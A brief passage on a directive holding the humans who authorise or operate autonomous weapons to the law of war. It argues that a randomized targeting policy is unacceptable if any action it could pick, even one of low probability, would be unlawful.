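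The directive requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, even when the computer draws an action at random. A commander who approves a randomized policy should therefore be able to defend every action the policy could choose. If one of the possible targets is unlawful, a low probability of choosing it does not make the policy acceptable.
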